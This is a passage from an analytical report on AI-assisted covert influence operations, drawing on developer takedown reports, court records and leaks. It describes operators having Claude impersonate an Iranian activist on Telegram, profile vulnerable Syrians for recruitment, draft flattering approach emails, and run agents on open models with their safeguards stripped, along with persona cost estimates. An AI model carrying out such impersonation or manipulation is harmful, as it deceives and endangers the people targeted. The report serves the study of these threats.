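Trolling Stone had more success with articles, some of which appeared on regional Argentine news sites. No Bell, a probably Russian operation, also had more success with articles. Its main persona was Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a researcher with a doctorate from Bergen. OpenAI found his name on 53 articles, many of them on African news sites, but found no credible evidence that he exists. That is more than the 28 stories CounterPunch had traced to Alice Donovan, a persona who got published in much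 the same way. Both operations reached the low end of Category Four because news outlets published their work, though their social media accounts mostly had small audiences.

The most explicit plan for something like Beth comes from China. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a team, probably at a private technology firm working for provincial governments, that wrote a report on how to operate on Facebook. The report recommended building trustworthy personas with a "daily life", mixing lifestyle posts with current affairs, and having the accounts interact. The team posed as Chinese immigrants, students and mothers in the United States, and drafted messages to a YouTuber to encourage a former Chinese police officer to talk about American policy failures. The public activity OpenAI found was much simpler. Accounts on X posted short comments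 and pictures blaming data centres for electricity bills, and hardly anyone responded.

Meta lists research among the things the operators of the International Burke Institute made with AI, but they had copied 34 of the 36 articles that OpenAI sampled from the institute's website. They mainly used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the site and replies to real users of Substack, a newsletter platform. The replies usually asked the user to follow the institute. Meta counted about 400 followers on Facebook and Instagram, whereas the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 subscribers each. OpenAI considered activity beyond both companies' own services when it rated the operation at the low end of Category Three.

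### The cases compared

The table follows the four levels of AI use, from drafting to live conversation. Most of the figures are for accounts, because the companies rarely say how many distinct characters an operation had. "Fish Food" is OpenAI's name for the Rybar case.

| Operation and operator | Level of AI use | Personas or accounts | Two-way contact with real people | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
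| Influence-as-a-service, 2025, unnamed contractor | Orchestrating accounts | Over 100 | Comments on users' posts, with no lasting exchange described | Nothing went viral |
| LKM Company, France | Content pipeline | Over 250 commenters | None described | 2 |
| BBS Bilisim, Turkey | Content pipeline, plus building the account software | About 1,000 | None described | 2 |
| UAE-linked operator | Drafting, from a stored doctrine file | About 300 | None described | 3 |
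| Kenyan operator | Drafting | Not stated | None described | 1 |
| Sneer Review, probably China | Drafting | Not stated | Accounts mostly answered one another | Low 3, if engagement was real |
| High Five, Comm&Sense Inc, Philippines | Drafting | Dozens | Comments on news posts, with few replies | 2 |
| VAGue Focus, probably China | Drafting and translation | 9 on X | Approached targets, with limited success | Low 2 for its public posts |
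| Uncle Spam, China | Drafting | Not stated | None described | 2 |
| STORM-2035, probably Iran | Drafting | Not stated | None described | 1 |
| Trolling Stone, several countries | Drafting | Not stated | Comments on a magazine's posts | Low 4 |
| No Bell, probably Russia | Drafting | One main byline | None described | Low 4 |
| Fish Food, Rybar-linked, Russia | Drafting | At least 10 | None described | Top 3 |
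| Data Center Bandwagon, probably China | Drafting | Not stated | Drafted messages to a YouTuber | No breakout found |
| International Burke Institute, Russia | Drafting | Not stated | Replies to Substack users | Low 3 |

Only the 2025 contractor used a model to decide what each account should do. In 12 of the 15 cases, the model mainly drafted or translated text, and a person or other software did the rest. Most of these operations therefore had no persistent AI personas, even if they ran many fake accounts.

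More accounts didn't bring a higher rating either. A network of a thousand accounts in Malaysia was rated Category Two, while one invented academic helped No Bell reach Category Four. Anthropic found that most of the content in its nine cases drew little or no authentic engagement, and that the widest real reach came through state media. In one of those cases, a Russian-speaking operator put Claude's scripts on a radio station in the Central African Republic every day. The Chinese law enforcement user's own figures show that fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, or about three in a thousand, had over 300 shares or comments. This evidence supports the sceptics' argument that propaganda is limited by a shortage of readers rather than of text.

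It has less bearing on relationships, because few of these networks tried to form any. The operators who held long conversations were usually targeting particular people. In another of Anthropic's nine cases, for example, operators cloned an Iranian activist's Telegram account and used it to talk to his contacts.

### What the companies don't catch or publish

Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as the most notable and novel it has found, and says they aren't typical misuse. This selection should make AI use look more sophisticated than it is. It includes a person who requested tweets in batches of 50, so the cases left out are probably even simpler. Nobody outside the companies can work out from these cases how common such use is. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, but that total includes hackers and scammers and doesn't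 show how many other persona networks went unreported or unnoticed.

Detection probably introduces the opposite bias. An account that asks for hundreds of political comments in a foreign language is easy to spot. OpenAI says that a meaningful share of the activity it investigates falls into a grey zone, where a request could be innocent or abusive depending on context. A request for help asking a friend about her mother's hip would look innocent unless the prompt also mentioned the levy. The most careful operators may use open-weight models and never appear in a developer's records.

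The low engagement of several operations partly reflects early bans, because Anthropic stopped them before they could build an audience. Early bans can obscure relationships even more. If a developer had banned Beth's operator in April, its report would have described only a few pleasantries between a nurse and a stranger.

The ratings can change. OpenAI originally placed Stop News, a Russian operation, in Category Three because British websites appeared to have formed partnerships with it. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, and other researchers then found that the operators had probably exploited flaws in those sites to add the content themselves, and OpenAI revised its assessment. Developers depend on outside researchers to find out what happens after content is posted. Outside research is especially valuable when the developer has a stake in the case,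 as OpenAI did when it investigated accounts spreading false claims about a leak of ChatGPT users' data.

Despite these gaps, the lack of long correspondences in the network cases is some evidence that the networks rarely hold them, because developers have caught them elsewhere. OpenAI banned a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, in which a chatbot posed as a flirtatious receptionist and human workers used ChatGPT to continue the conversation. The scammers' records suggest they were handling hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day. A scammer can make money from each person who trusts the character, which covers the cost of the accounts and staff, but an operator who wants votes against a hospital levy gets at most one vote from each person.

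## AI personas that cultivate particular people

Most of the networks that AI developers have caught were addressing large audiences. A few operators used a model to interact with specific people, which is closer to what Beth does with Maria. Some of these operators were spies or fraudsters, but they needed many of the same skills as someone running a political persona. The cases differ most in how much of the relationship the model handled.

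### An activist's friends

In one of the operations Anthropic exposed in September 2026, Claude held live political conversations in the name of a real activist. Anthropic linked the operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group, and its political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI). At least four of the people running the operation worked for the NCRI's official media outlets.

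The operators shared an AI agent built on Claude. They had it clone the activist's personal Telegram account and told it, in Persian, that it was now the activist. The agent read about 8,400 of his posts to copy his style, then discussed politics with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts were unaware that AI was involved.

This is the clearest published example of a model conducting political conversations with particular people. But the activist's contacts already trusted him, so the model didn't have to earn their trust. Suppose Maria has an old friend called Denise. A model that took over Denise's account could bring up the hospital levy on the first day, without spending two months asking about a hip. It would have to avoid contradicting things that Denise and Maria both remember, and Denise's public posts would be little help with that. The Iranian case suggests that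 a model can pass as an existing friend, at least for a while, but it doesn't show that a model can build a new friendship.

The operators also analysed roughly 52,000 archived messages to write psychological profiles of dozens of the people in Iran they were talking to. If there were 50 profiles, each would draw on about 1,000 messages. Beth and Maria would need about eight months to write 1,000 messages if each sent two a day. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the archived messages Claude wrote, and some may come from genuine conversations before the impersonation began.

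Separately, the operators scraped more than 500 social media channels and sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history. Such profiles could give a persona the memory that Beth needs. But the agent's memory files, as Anthropic describes them, didn't hold these profiles, and Anthropic doesn't mention the operators giving the agent a person's profile before it wrote to them.

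The memory files allowed the agent to keep producing content without a person directing each session, but people still supervised much of the work. Correctors passed content up to managers, and a committee had to approve it. A committee can hardly check every reply in a live chat in advance, as it can an Instagram post, so the conversations may have had less oversight than the rest of the campaign.

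The operators sometimes treated their contacts more like a mailing list than as individuals. The impersonation accounts sent a fabricated breaking news headline to more than 30 of them at once. Anthropic mentions recruitment inside Iran in its heading for the case, but doesn't report that anyone joined the group or changed their mind. It rated the operation Category Two because it had found the material only on the network's own media and amplifier accounts.

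### Recruiting informants in Syria

Claude had a different role in an attempt to recruit informants in Syria. The operator, who worked in Chinese and spoke no Arabic, wanted to learn about Uyghur units that had recently joined the new Syrian army. Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from western China, and the Chinese government considers the members of these units terrorists. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

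The operator used other software to collect messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, and had Claude turn them into profiles in Chinese. The profiles identified people who were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned, and noted who still had relatives in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region. Claude also scored candidates by how approachable they seemed. The operator then contacted people who might have access to the units and offered to pay them for reports.

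Over several days of outreach, Claude drafted the messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they arrived and advised the operator on what to do next. The operator also had Claude play an Arabic-speaking expert who checked the messages for dialect, military vocabulary and psychology. Finally, Claude formatted the results for what Anthropic suspects was a handover to a case officer, the intelligence officer who would manage a recruit.

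Language was a serious obstacle for people who ran personas by hand. The Saudi expert Ali Al-Ahmed noticed a Persian letter in Mona Rahman's Arabic, and Russian officers searched online for English phrases before publishing as Guccifer 2.0. The Syrian case is good evidence that a model can largely remove this obstacle, because the operator could not have kept up the conversation alone. But the checks were weaker than they sound, because Claude was reviewing its own drafts and the operator couldn't read Arabic well enough to notice if both the draft and the review were wrong.

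Claude helped at every stage, but a person still decided whom to approach and why. This was a live conversation in manual mode, so it doesn't qualify as a persistent AI persona. It was also much shorter than the Marcella Flores case, in which Iranian hackers sent friendly messages for months. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone accepted the money.

Claude declined several of the operator's requests, including help with covert interrogation and with creating fake personas on a large scale. Those refusals would be a bigger problem for someone who wanted 850 personas like Beth than for someone who wanted one informant, because a request for hundreds of invented people is harder to pass off as ordinary work than a request to translate a single message.

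Another of Anthropic's cases involved personas that might have been meant for infiltration. Anthropic linked the operator to S2T, an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company. The operator had more than 255 synthetic accounts and used Claude to write posts in four languages for people on both sides of Iranian politics. In an older brochure, S2T offered fake accounts that could join private WhatsApp and Telegram groups. Anthropic thinks the posts might have helped such accounts win trust, but it stopped the project at the pilot stage and found no evidence that anyone had used the accounts on real targets.

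### First messages with no known reply

To start relationships with strangers, several operators, probably in China, used ChatGPT for opening messages meant to get a reply.

In February 2026, OpenAI described one group as doing "virtual targeting", its term for what looked like attempts to recruit people by approaching them online. The group drafted emails to US state officials and to policy analysts in business and finance. It presented the emails as coming from Nimbus Hub Consulting, supposedly a Hong Kong company, and offered paid advisory work. The users asked ChatGPT to flatter recipients by citing their careers in government and to suggest an early move to a video call. One user uploaded screenshots of an American's LinkedIn profile to tailor the email to that person's background.

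The model wrote emails meant to start a relationship, but OpenAI couldn't tell whether the group had sent them and saw no sign of a reply.

One of the users also asked for help installing live face-swapping software, which suggests that the group expected some targets to want to see a face. In 2020, a supposed editor at PeaceData, the Russian website that hired freelancers, had refused a video call. Live face-swapping could allow an operator to accept one, though this user was a self-described novice who needed step-by-step instructions.

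The team behind the Chinese campaign against American data centres used ChatGPT to draft messages to a YouTuber in the voices of invented Chinese immigrants. OpenAI described this as an apparently new way to encourage an influencer to criticise the United States.

OpenAI reported only that the team had asked for the drafts, but the approach could work in theory. A YouTuber who receives ten friendly messages asking for a video on a subject may take them as a sign of what viewers want, and the operator doesn't have to change anyone's political views. Sending such messages would also be cheaper than posting thousands of comments that few people read.

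Some operators appear to sell both public campaigns and private recruitment. Neowin's *OpenAI exposes secret propaganda campaigns tied to multiple countries* describes a China-linked group that posed as journalists and geopolitical analysts, and analysed correspondence addressed to a US senator. The group also used ChatGPT to write marketing material that offered to run fake social media campaigns and recruit intelligence sources for clients.

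Operators who offer money don't need the patience that Beth shows with Maria. A stranger who offers a consultant's fee has to seem able to pay, which is easier than seeming to be a friend. But the offer may put people off, because an email from an unknown company promising easy money looks like a scam.

### An employer and seven journalists

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes two campaigns, which the company exposed in October 2026, that had far more success with particular people. Neither seems to have relied on a model to conduct the relationships.

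The Russian campaign, which OpenAI named Dark Clark, ran the Social Research Center, supposedly a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The operators appear to have controlled it through an invented character called Mia Clark. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre recruited real people in Latin America, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. They did their research in good faith, and much of what the centre published seems to have been their own work rather than AI-generated.

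These relationships are among the most productive in any of the AI-related cases, since the staff did actual work for an invented person. But the staff were employees, so Clark didn't have to change their opinions or become their friend. OpenAI found signs of a connection to a group that has reportedly taken over influence work from Yevgeny Prigozhin, founder of the Internet Research Agency. If the connection is real, the method may have come from the same circles as PeaceData, whose invented editors also hired real people.

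There is little sign that ChatGPT wrote Mia Clark's messages to the staff. The operators mainly used it to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them produce campaign material. Antoniuk mentions exceptions, including fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. The operators could have used another company's model for the messages, but the simpler explanation is that they wrote them themselves.

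OpenAI rated Dark Clark Category Five, the first operation it has disrupted at that level. The rating is weak evidence of how valuable Clark's relationships were. The operators said that in May 2026 they used a fake email address to pose as Lima's regional education authority and told schools to hold events about Ukraine. The events were to mention Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose record is especially sensitive in Poland. Bot Mutiny notes that matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

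An operation reaches Category Five when a prominent figure amplifies its message, so the Polish politician's reaction alone might justify the rating. That reaction depended on a head teacher obeying what looked like an official instruction, which can be emailed to a stranger. OpenAI also warns that the operators claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with.

In the Iranian campaign Bogus Bylines, operators posed as seven invented journalists and offered online publications articles about the conflict between Iran and the United States. They gave the journalists biographies, mostly placing them in the United States, and accounts on several social networks. They used ChatGPT to polish the articles and draft the pitches to editors. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) recounts how one persona, a supposed freelance writer named Ervin B. Hoskins, used a column in a small Florida newspaper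 to warn Americans about the consequences of the war.

OpenAI found almost 100 articles published under the seven names in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, or about 14 per journalist and roughly one a month each. Alice Donovan, whom Russian officers ran by hand and with much plagiarism, had 28 stories in about 20 months. AI evidently made it easier to run seven journalists, but on average each placed articles no faster than Donovan had. This fits the sceptics' view that the supply of text isn't the main constraint, since an editor accepts a limited number of columns from one freelancer.

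The articles average about eight per outlet, so some editors probably accepted several pieces from the same names. Other placements involved no editor. One persona, for example, posted in the community section of the American political site Daily Kos, where staff don't review contributions before publication. The number of articles therefore overstates the number of people the operators persuaded.

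ChatGPT clearly replaced native speakers. PeaceData had hired freelancers for their English, which created witnesses. The Iranian operators could get publishable English from ChatGPT without telling anyone else what they were doing. The personas also lasted fairly well. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) points out that one of the names, Michael Harrison, had already attracted attention in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign, yet articles under the group's bylines kept appearing until October.

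OpenAI rated the articles Category Four. It rated the operators' mass-produced comments, which drew little engagement, as Category Two. It judged that both the Russian and Iranian campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", and that AI made some of the work easier.

### Romance fraud

Fraudsters have more experience than propagandists at running many fake relationships at once. Anthropic's September 2026 report mentions a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud users, and OpenAI described a romance scam it called Date Bait from start to finish. OpenAI divides such scams into three stages: the ping, which makes contact; the zing, which creates an emotion; and the sting, which takes the money.

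For the ping, the scammers advertised a fake dating and escort service on social media, targeting Indonesian men whose interests included golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which offered a menu of women and relationships and then sent the men to the messaging app Telegram.

On Telegram, human workers and automated messages continued the flirtation and steered the men to a fake dating platform. There the receptionist handed each man to a "mentor", a worker who used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing him to complete paid "missions". The scam also used AI-generated announcements that congratulated imaginary clients on their prizes, which made it look as if other people were winning.

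For the sting, the scammers invented a large final fee. In one letter they demanded 20.5 million rupiah, about $1,200, although OpenAI's report gives the sum as $12,000. Once a victim had paid as much as he could, the scammers blocked him and closed the case.

The operation divided its staff into departments for finding leads, receiving them and supervising the work. ChatGPT produced daily reports that listed each victim, the staff assigned to him and how much they expected to eventually take from him. OpenAI thinks the scam probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, but its figures come mainly from the scammers' own messages, and it couldn't verify them.

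Much of this organisation would work for political personas. The Internet Research Agency already kept a list of Americans with notes on what its personas had asked them to do, and a model writing daily reports could keep such records faster. Political operations could also use models for translation. In another scam that OpenAI exposed, workers posing as lawyers mostly used ChatGPT to translate private messages to and from their victims. A political operation could also use a model for greetings and small talk and bring in a person when a contact became promising.

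Advertising would work less well in politics than it did for the scammers, who used it to draw in interested men instead of slowly messaging strangers. A political advertisement also attracts people who like what it offers, but most of them already agree. That might be enough for an operator who wants to fill a rally. It doesn't help Beth, who needs to reach voters who are undecided about the levy.

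Political operators also differ from romance scammers in that they collect no money from the people they persuade. In the hypothetical levy campaign, 850 personas kept up 6,000 conversations for two months and changed 300 votes. Accounts and text cost about $86,000, or $287 a vote, so somebody has to think the votes are worth that much. If a romance scam had the same costs and also succeeded with 300 people, it would take in $360,000 at $1,200 per victim. Even at $300 each, it would collect $90,000, enough to cover the accounts and text but not the scammers' wages.

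Scammers also find out quickly what works because they can see whether the money arrives, whereas Beth's operator can't see how Maria votes. A payment is hard to reverse, but if Maria discovers in October that Beth is fake, she can still vote for the levy in November, and she may be angry enough to tell the rest of the nurses' group. A scammer needs each victim to stay deceived only until the last transfer, while an operator who wants a lasting change of opinion needs many people to stay convinced after the persona stops messaging them.

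Romance fraud is a better guide to political operations that need one action from one person. An editor who accepts an article or an official who makes an introduction has given the operator something useful, even if he regrets it a week later.

### Who conducted the relationships

The table lists the stages of each relationship separately, because a model that only writes the first email has done much less than one that answers the replies.

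| Case | Making contact | Keeping it up | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEK-linked impersonation | Contacts already knew the activist | Claude, in his voice | No change of mind reported |
| Recruitment in Syria | Claude drafted, and the operator chose the targets | The operator, with Claude translating and advising | None reported |
| Nimbus Hub emails | ChatGPT drafted | No conversation seen | No sign of a reply |
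| Messages to a YouTuber | ChatGPT drafted | No conversation seen | None reported |
| Dark Clark | Not described | Apparently people, as Mia Clark | Staff did research in good faith |
| Bogus Bylines | ChatGPT drafted pitches | Not described | Almost 100 articles |
| Date Bait | A chatbot, after advertisements | Workers using ChatGPT, plus automation | Payments, by the scammers' own account |

Only two of these cases, the impersonated activist and the romance scam, clearly involved a model writing its own replies to people. The scam also relied on human workers for the stages that brought in the money. The two influence campaigns with the best-documented results, Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines, mostly used the model for writing and office work.

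Few published cases involve live AI-assisted relationships. Bot Mutiny cites OpenAI's count of 30 covert influence operations exposed in two and a half years, and Anthropic has published accounts of at least ten. The Telegram impersonation appears to be the only one of these in which a model held private political conversations with people chosen in advance. There are probably more such cases, because private messages are hard for outsiders to find.

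People supervised most of this work, perhaps because the targets were valuable. A state official or an informant inside an army unit is worth an employee's full attention, and a single odd reply could lose the contact. Supervision matters less when each relationship is worth little, as with the thousands of councillors, union secretaries and group moderators whom an operator could never have had enough staff to befriend. No published case shows a model cultivating people like these in large numbers. The nearest equivalent is the Iranian operators' approach to editors at about a dozen outlets.

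## Investigations, court records and leaked files

When an operator runs an open-weight model privately, its developer cannot see how it is used, so the evidence has to come from courts, leaks, journalists and independent researchers.

The evidence in these sources varies in strength. An FBI agent who swears an affidavit risks prosecution for lying in it. A leaked file can be genuine and still describe something its author only hoped to build. Others can check what researchers observed if the accounts or code are still online. A company's description of its own product is advertising. Some of the boldest claims from 2026 come from unnamed American officials, who may be well informed but haven't published their evidence.

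| Case | Operator | How outsiders learned of it | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meliorator, 2022 to 2024 | Staff of the Russian broadcaster RT and an intelligence officer | Search warrants and a technical advisory | Sworn, plus code that investigators observed |
| GoLaxy | A Chinese technology company | Internal files | Leaked |
| PRISONBREAK, 2023 to 2025 | Probably an Israeli agency or its contractor | A study of X accounts | Observed |
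| Iranian meme network, 2026 | People in Iran | A Meta takedown, then a newspaper investigation | Accounts observed, use of agents on officials' word |
| Chinese trial, 2026 | State-backed, according to officials | The same newspaper investigation | Officials' word |
| IntelEye, 2026 | A company in Tel Aviv | The same newspaper investigation | Observed by Meta and admitted by the company |
| The Wire by Acutus, from December 2025 | Anonymous | A suspicious email, then the site's own code | Observed, with the funding alleged |

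### Meliorator's souls and thoughts

In July 2024, the Justice Department (2024) announced that it had seized two internet domains and searched 968 X accounts belonging to a Russian bot farm. Many of the accounts posed as Americans. The idea came from a senior RT employee, who pitched it to his superiors in early 2022, according to Talking Points Memo's *Feds Say They've Unraveled A Russian Bot Network*. The Justice Department says, citing affidavits, that an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, set up a private intelligence organisation in 2023 with the Kremlin's approval and money. Its members, who included RT employees, had access to the bot farm.

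The operators had used the two domains to run their own email servers, which supplied an address for each account they registered. As a result, hundreds of supposedly unrelated people had email addresses at the same two obscure domains. CyberScoop reports that warrants issued on 27 June required the domain registrar to redirect both domains to FBI servers.

The software behind the accounts was called Meliorator. In the FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), agencies from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands explain how it worked.

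1. In a control panel, the operator created "souls", the stored identities. The operator picked an archetype or particular details, and the software filled in the rest, including a location, political views and a biography.
2. The software registered each soul on X and kept its details in a database.
3. The operator then assigned "thoughts", which were automated actions such as liking, sharing or commenting on a post. A thought could apply to one soul or to a whole group.

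As a "soul", or persona, Beth would have had a name, a photograph, a home in Ohio and a set of opinions. Her "archetype" would have stayed the same for as long as the account existed. An operator could have used a single "thought", or instruction, to make her and 200 other souls share a video attacking the hospital levy.

There were three persona archetypes. The first had a full profile and did most of the posting. The second had an almost empty profile and mainly liked other posts. The operators built the third from data collected by a web crawler so that it would show no trace of AI. They used it to gain followers and amplify disinformation, and the agencies thought it looked the most legitimate.

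The "AI-enhanced bot farm" used less AI than that name suggests. The agencies say the operators used AI to make profile photographs. Many of the other details came from Faker, a free tool that programmers often use to fill test databases with made-up names and addresses. Neither the press release nor the advisory identifies a language model that wrote the posts.

Meliorator is best understood as an early design for a persistent persona, with a stored identity and automated behaviour but little conversation. The database stored Beth's identity, but the advisory doesn't mention any record of what Maria had told her. The software could answer private messages, but its designers generally avoided them to limit the need to respond in real time. If each of the 968 accounts had received two messages a day, answering all 1,900 or so by hand would have taken ten employees working at Cyber Front Z's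 pace of 200 comments a shift. At the GPT-6 Luna prices used earlier, a model could now write those replies for about $2 a day, which makes them one of the cheapest parts of running a persona.

The published examples don't suggest that much effort went into the personas' characters. Three of four posts from October and November 2023 were videos of Vladimir Putin, including one, posted by a supposed Minneapolis resident, in which Putin gave his views on Polish, Ukrainian and Lithuanian territory. The personas also mostly followed accounts with more than 100,000 followers, which the agencies say helped them avoid detection, whereas Beth joins a nurses' group with 300 members.

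The evidence about who ran the bot farm comes from sworn affidavits, so it is stronger than most evidence researchers have on influence operations. But a search warrant requires only probable cause, a much lower standard than a conviction, and the Russians described in the affidavits had no chance to respond before a judge approved the warrant. The technical evidence is firmer because the advisory reproduces parts of the code. Neither the affidavits nor the advisory gives figures for views or replies, so the effect on readers is unknown. X had suspended a significant number of the accounts before the government acted.

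### The GoLaxy files

Researchers at Vanderbilt University's Institute of National Security obtained GoLaxy's internal documents and described them in the New York Times in August 2025. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) describes signs that the company was running AI-assisted influence campaigns aimed at Taiwan and Hong Kong. GoLaxy's tools included an open-source reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and the company appears to use AI to mine people's social media profiles and produce content.

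Profile mining is an important addition to Meliorator's design, which stored facts about Beth. A system like GoLaxy's could also store facts about Maria. If Maria had posted about her mother's hip, Beth could ask about it in her first message.

The researchers wrote that the content "feels authentic, adapts in real-time and avoids detection". A vendor would promise a client the same qualities, and the files can't establish all of them. Whether a post feels authentic depends on how readers react to it. A persona that has avoided detection may be well made, or it may have been so inactive that nobody looked. Internal documents are more reliable than a brochure because employees have less reason to oversell a product to one another, although a progress report written for a manager can also be optimistic.

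The GoLaxy leak is good evidence that a Chinese company was working on AI personas for political use, but much weaker evidence that those personas had conversations with anyone. The best proof of deployment would be real accounts that behave as the files describe, which OpenAI found for Sneer Review. Leaked files can't provide that proof without outside data, which may be why Axios writes that GoLaxy "seems to be" using the technology.

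The choice of model also limits how long the personas could have lasted. DeepSeek released its first open reasoning model in January 2025, so by August no persona could have run on it for more than about seven months. That would still be long enough for Beth, who took two months to bring up the levy with Maria.

### Fifty accounts calling for revolt

In October 2025, Citizen Lab published a study of more than 50 fake X profiles that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. Citizen Lab called the network PRISONBREAK and thought the most likely operator was an Israeli government agency or a closely supervised contractor. *AI-Enabled Influence Operation Against Iran* (Schneier, 2025) reproduces the key findings.

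The operators created the network in 2023, but almost all of its activity began in January 2025. At least some of its activity in June seems to have coincided with Israel's military campaign against Iran. By then, the profiles looked about two years old but had only a few months of activity behind them, so account age was again a poor guide to how long a persona had existed.

Real users engaged little with the posts, but some still received tens of thousands of views because the operators put them in large public communities on X and may also have paid to promote them. Operators with few followers usually reach readers this way, and it doesn't require a convincing character. For a call to revolt during a bombing campaign, timing matters more than how long readers have known the poster.

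The study shows that outsiders can find an AI-enabled network without help from an AI developer. According to a passage quoted in the comments under Schneier's post, Darren Linvill's team at Clemson University identified the first 37 accounts. The study adds little to the evidence on relationships because none of its key findings concerns private messages or long exchanges.

### Agents without safeguards

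*Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, New York Times, 18 September 2026) makes the boldest claims about automation. It reports that operators in Iran, China and Israel built agents on Chinese open-source models and released hundreds of them. According to officials and security researchers, the agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with false posts about politics and coordinated their messages. In most cases, the operators had turned off the safeguards that would normally prevent this.

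A developer's safeguards can matter. Claude refused when an operator recruiting informants in Syria asked for help creating fake personas on a large scale. But someone who controls a downloaded model can remove its tendency to refuse, and no developer can ban them.

If agents can open accounts reliably, an operator's costs would change far more than they would from another fall in the price of text. In the hypothetical levy campaign, the accounts cost $85,000 and the text about $1,000. But Frenkel and colleagues describe the campaigns as crude, and a claim that agents opened accounts doesn't show how many lasted a week.

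The Iranian campaign targeted Americans. ChinaTechNews' *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's report, says the campaign's accounts posed as ordinary Americans in major cities, posted memes critical of Republicans and had nearly 80,000 followers. The campaign is almost certainly the network of 35 Facebook and Instagram accounts that Meta described in August, which had about 79,400 Instagram followers and used the same activist and student personas.

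Meta and the officials give different impressions of how much of the work AI did. Meta's case study describes human operators who used AI for some of their content, and doesn't mention agents. Axios, which first reported the story, did not find the tactics especially novel. A month later, the New York Times included the same campaign among operations described as "first-of-their-kind".

Both versions could be right. Meta can see how accounts behave and where they connect from, but it can't see what software is running on a computer in Iran. American intelligence agencies may have seen it. Officials may also have described several campaigns together, and the Iranian one may have been less automated than the others. Readers outside government can't tell which explanation is correct. The accounts and their followers were observed, but the claim about the agents' role comes from unnamed sources.

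This uncertainty makes it harder to interpret the private messages in which the accounts unsuccessfully proposed collaborations to politicians and news outlets. The messages could be a rare attempt by AI to cultivate influential strangers without much human help, or ordinary pitches written by people. Either way, the personas asked for something very early, as Mona Rahman did when she sent Ali Al-Ahmed a link after a few pleasantries. Their failure doesn't show what would have happened if they had first spent two months getting to know a newsroom.

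Very little is public about the Chinese campaign. According to ChinaTechNews' summary, officials said that it experimented with the same combination of agents and open models. The summary gives no number of accounts and no result. The officials' account is evidence of interest in this approach, and perhaps of a working prototype.

Two Six Technologies studied pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X and concluded that the operators were "not widely adopting AI agents to create new accounts" and were reusing old ones. It suggested that the operators might lack the skills, or that X might be well enough protected. This is consistent with the New York Times report, because a trial involving a few hundred accounts would be hard to notice in a count of 5,000 to 11,000, and the study didn't cover Iran. The findings do suggest that fully automated campaigns were still unusual in 2026. Kyle Crichton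 of Georgetown University told the newspaper that he expects them to become more common, partly because agents can look more like human users.

### IntelEye's safety experiment

IntelEye is a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group. Its agents ran on a DeepSeek model and posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu in the months before Israel's October 2026 election. *NYT*, another summary of the investigation, published by The Jerusalem Post, includes an unusually detailed account from IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek.

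Sellek said that IntelEye had bought 10,000 social media accounts and handed control of them to autonomous agents, but that only about 1,000 were operational. The agents commented on posts to boost engagement but, by his account in the newspaper, weren't very successful. They didn't handle every stage of the campaign, since the company bought the accounts instead of having the agents open them.

Sellek may have meant that nine in ten accounts were unusable, or only that IntelEye never switched most of them on. If they were unusable, his figures are some of the best public evidence on what it takes to run personas in bulk. An operator who wanted 850 working personas for the levy campaign would have to buy 8,500 accounts.

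He said the company was doing defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards. "IntelEye does not operate influence campaigns," he told the newspaper. This is plausible, since security companies do test dangerous tools, and a client with a stake in the election would seldom pay for comments on both sides. But a company could also post on both sides to demonstrate a product to future clients or to stir up an argument.

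For a proper experiment, IntelEye could have warned the platforms in advance and recruited volunteers who knew that some of the accounts were fake. Sellek acknowledged that the company should have told the platforms. IntelEye's intentions made no difference to the experience of an Israeli voter who argued with one of the accounts. According to ChinaTechNews, Meta found and removed most of them, describing them as a coordinated effort to create inauthentic accounts on several platforms.

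Admissions like Sellek's are generally more believable than boasts. Tal Hanan of Team Jorge was trying to make a sale, whereas Sellek had no commercial reason to say that most of his accounts didn't work. However, he had a reason to make the project sound small and ineffective, because that fits better with calling it an experiment.

IntelEye may be unrelated to the Israeli influence-for-hire company in Meta's August report, although both used AI to write comments. Meta lists eight countries that the company's network targeted, including France and Togo, and Israel isn't one of them.

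### A reporter called Michael Chen

In April 2026, a reporter named Michael Chen emailed Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, seeking comment on a Tennessee AI bill for a news site called The Wire by Acutus. Chen gave the article's full title in advance, framed the subject in loaded terms and offered only a written interview.

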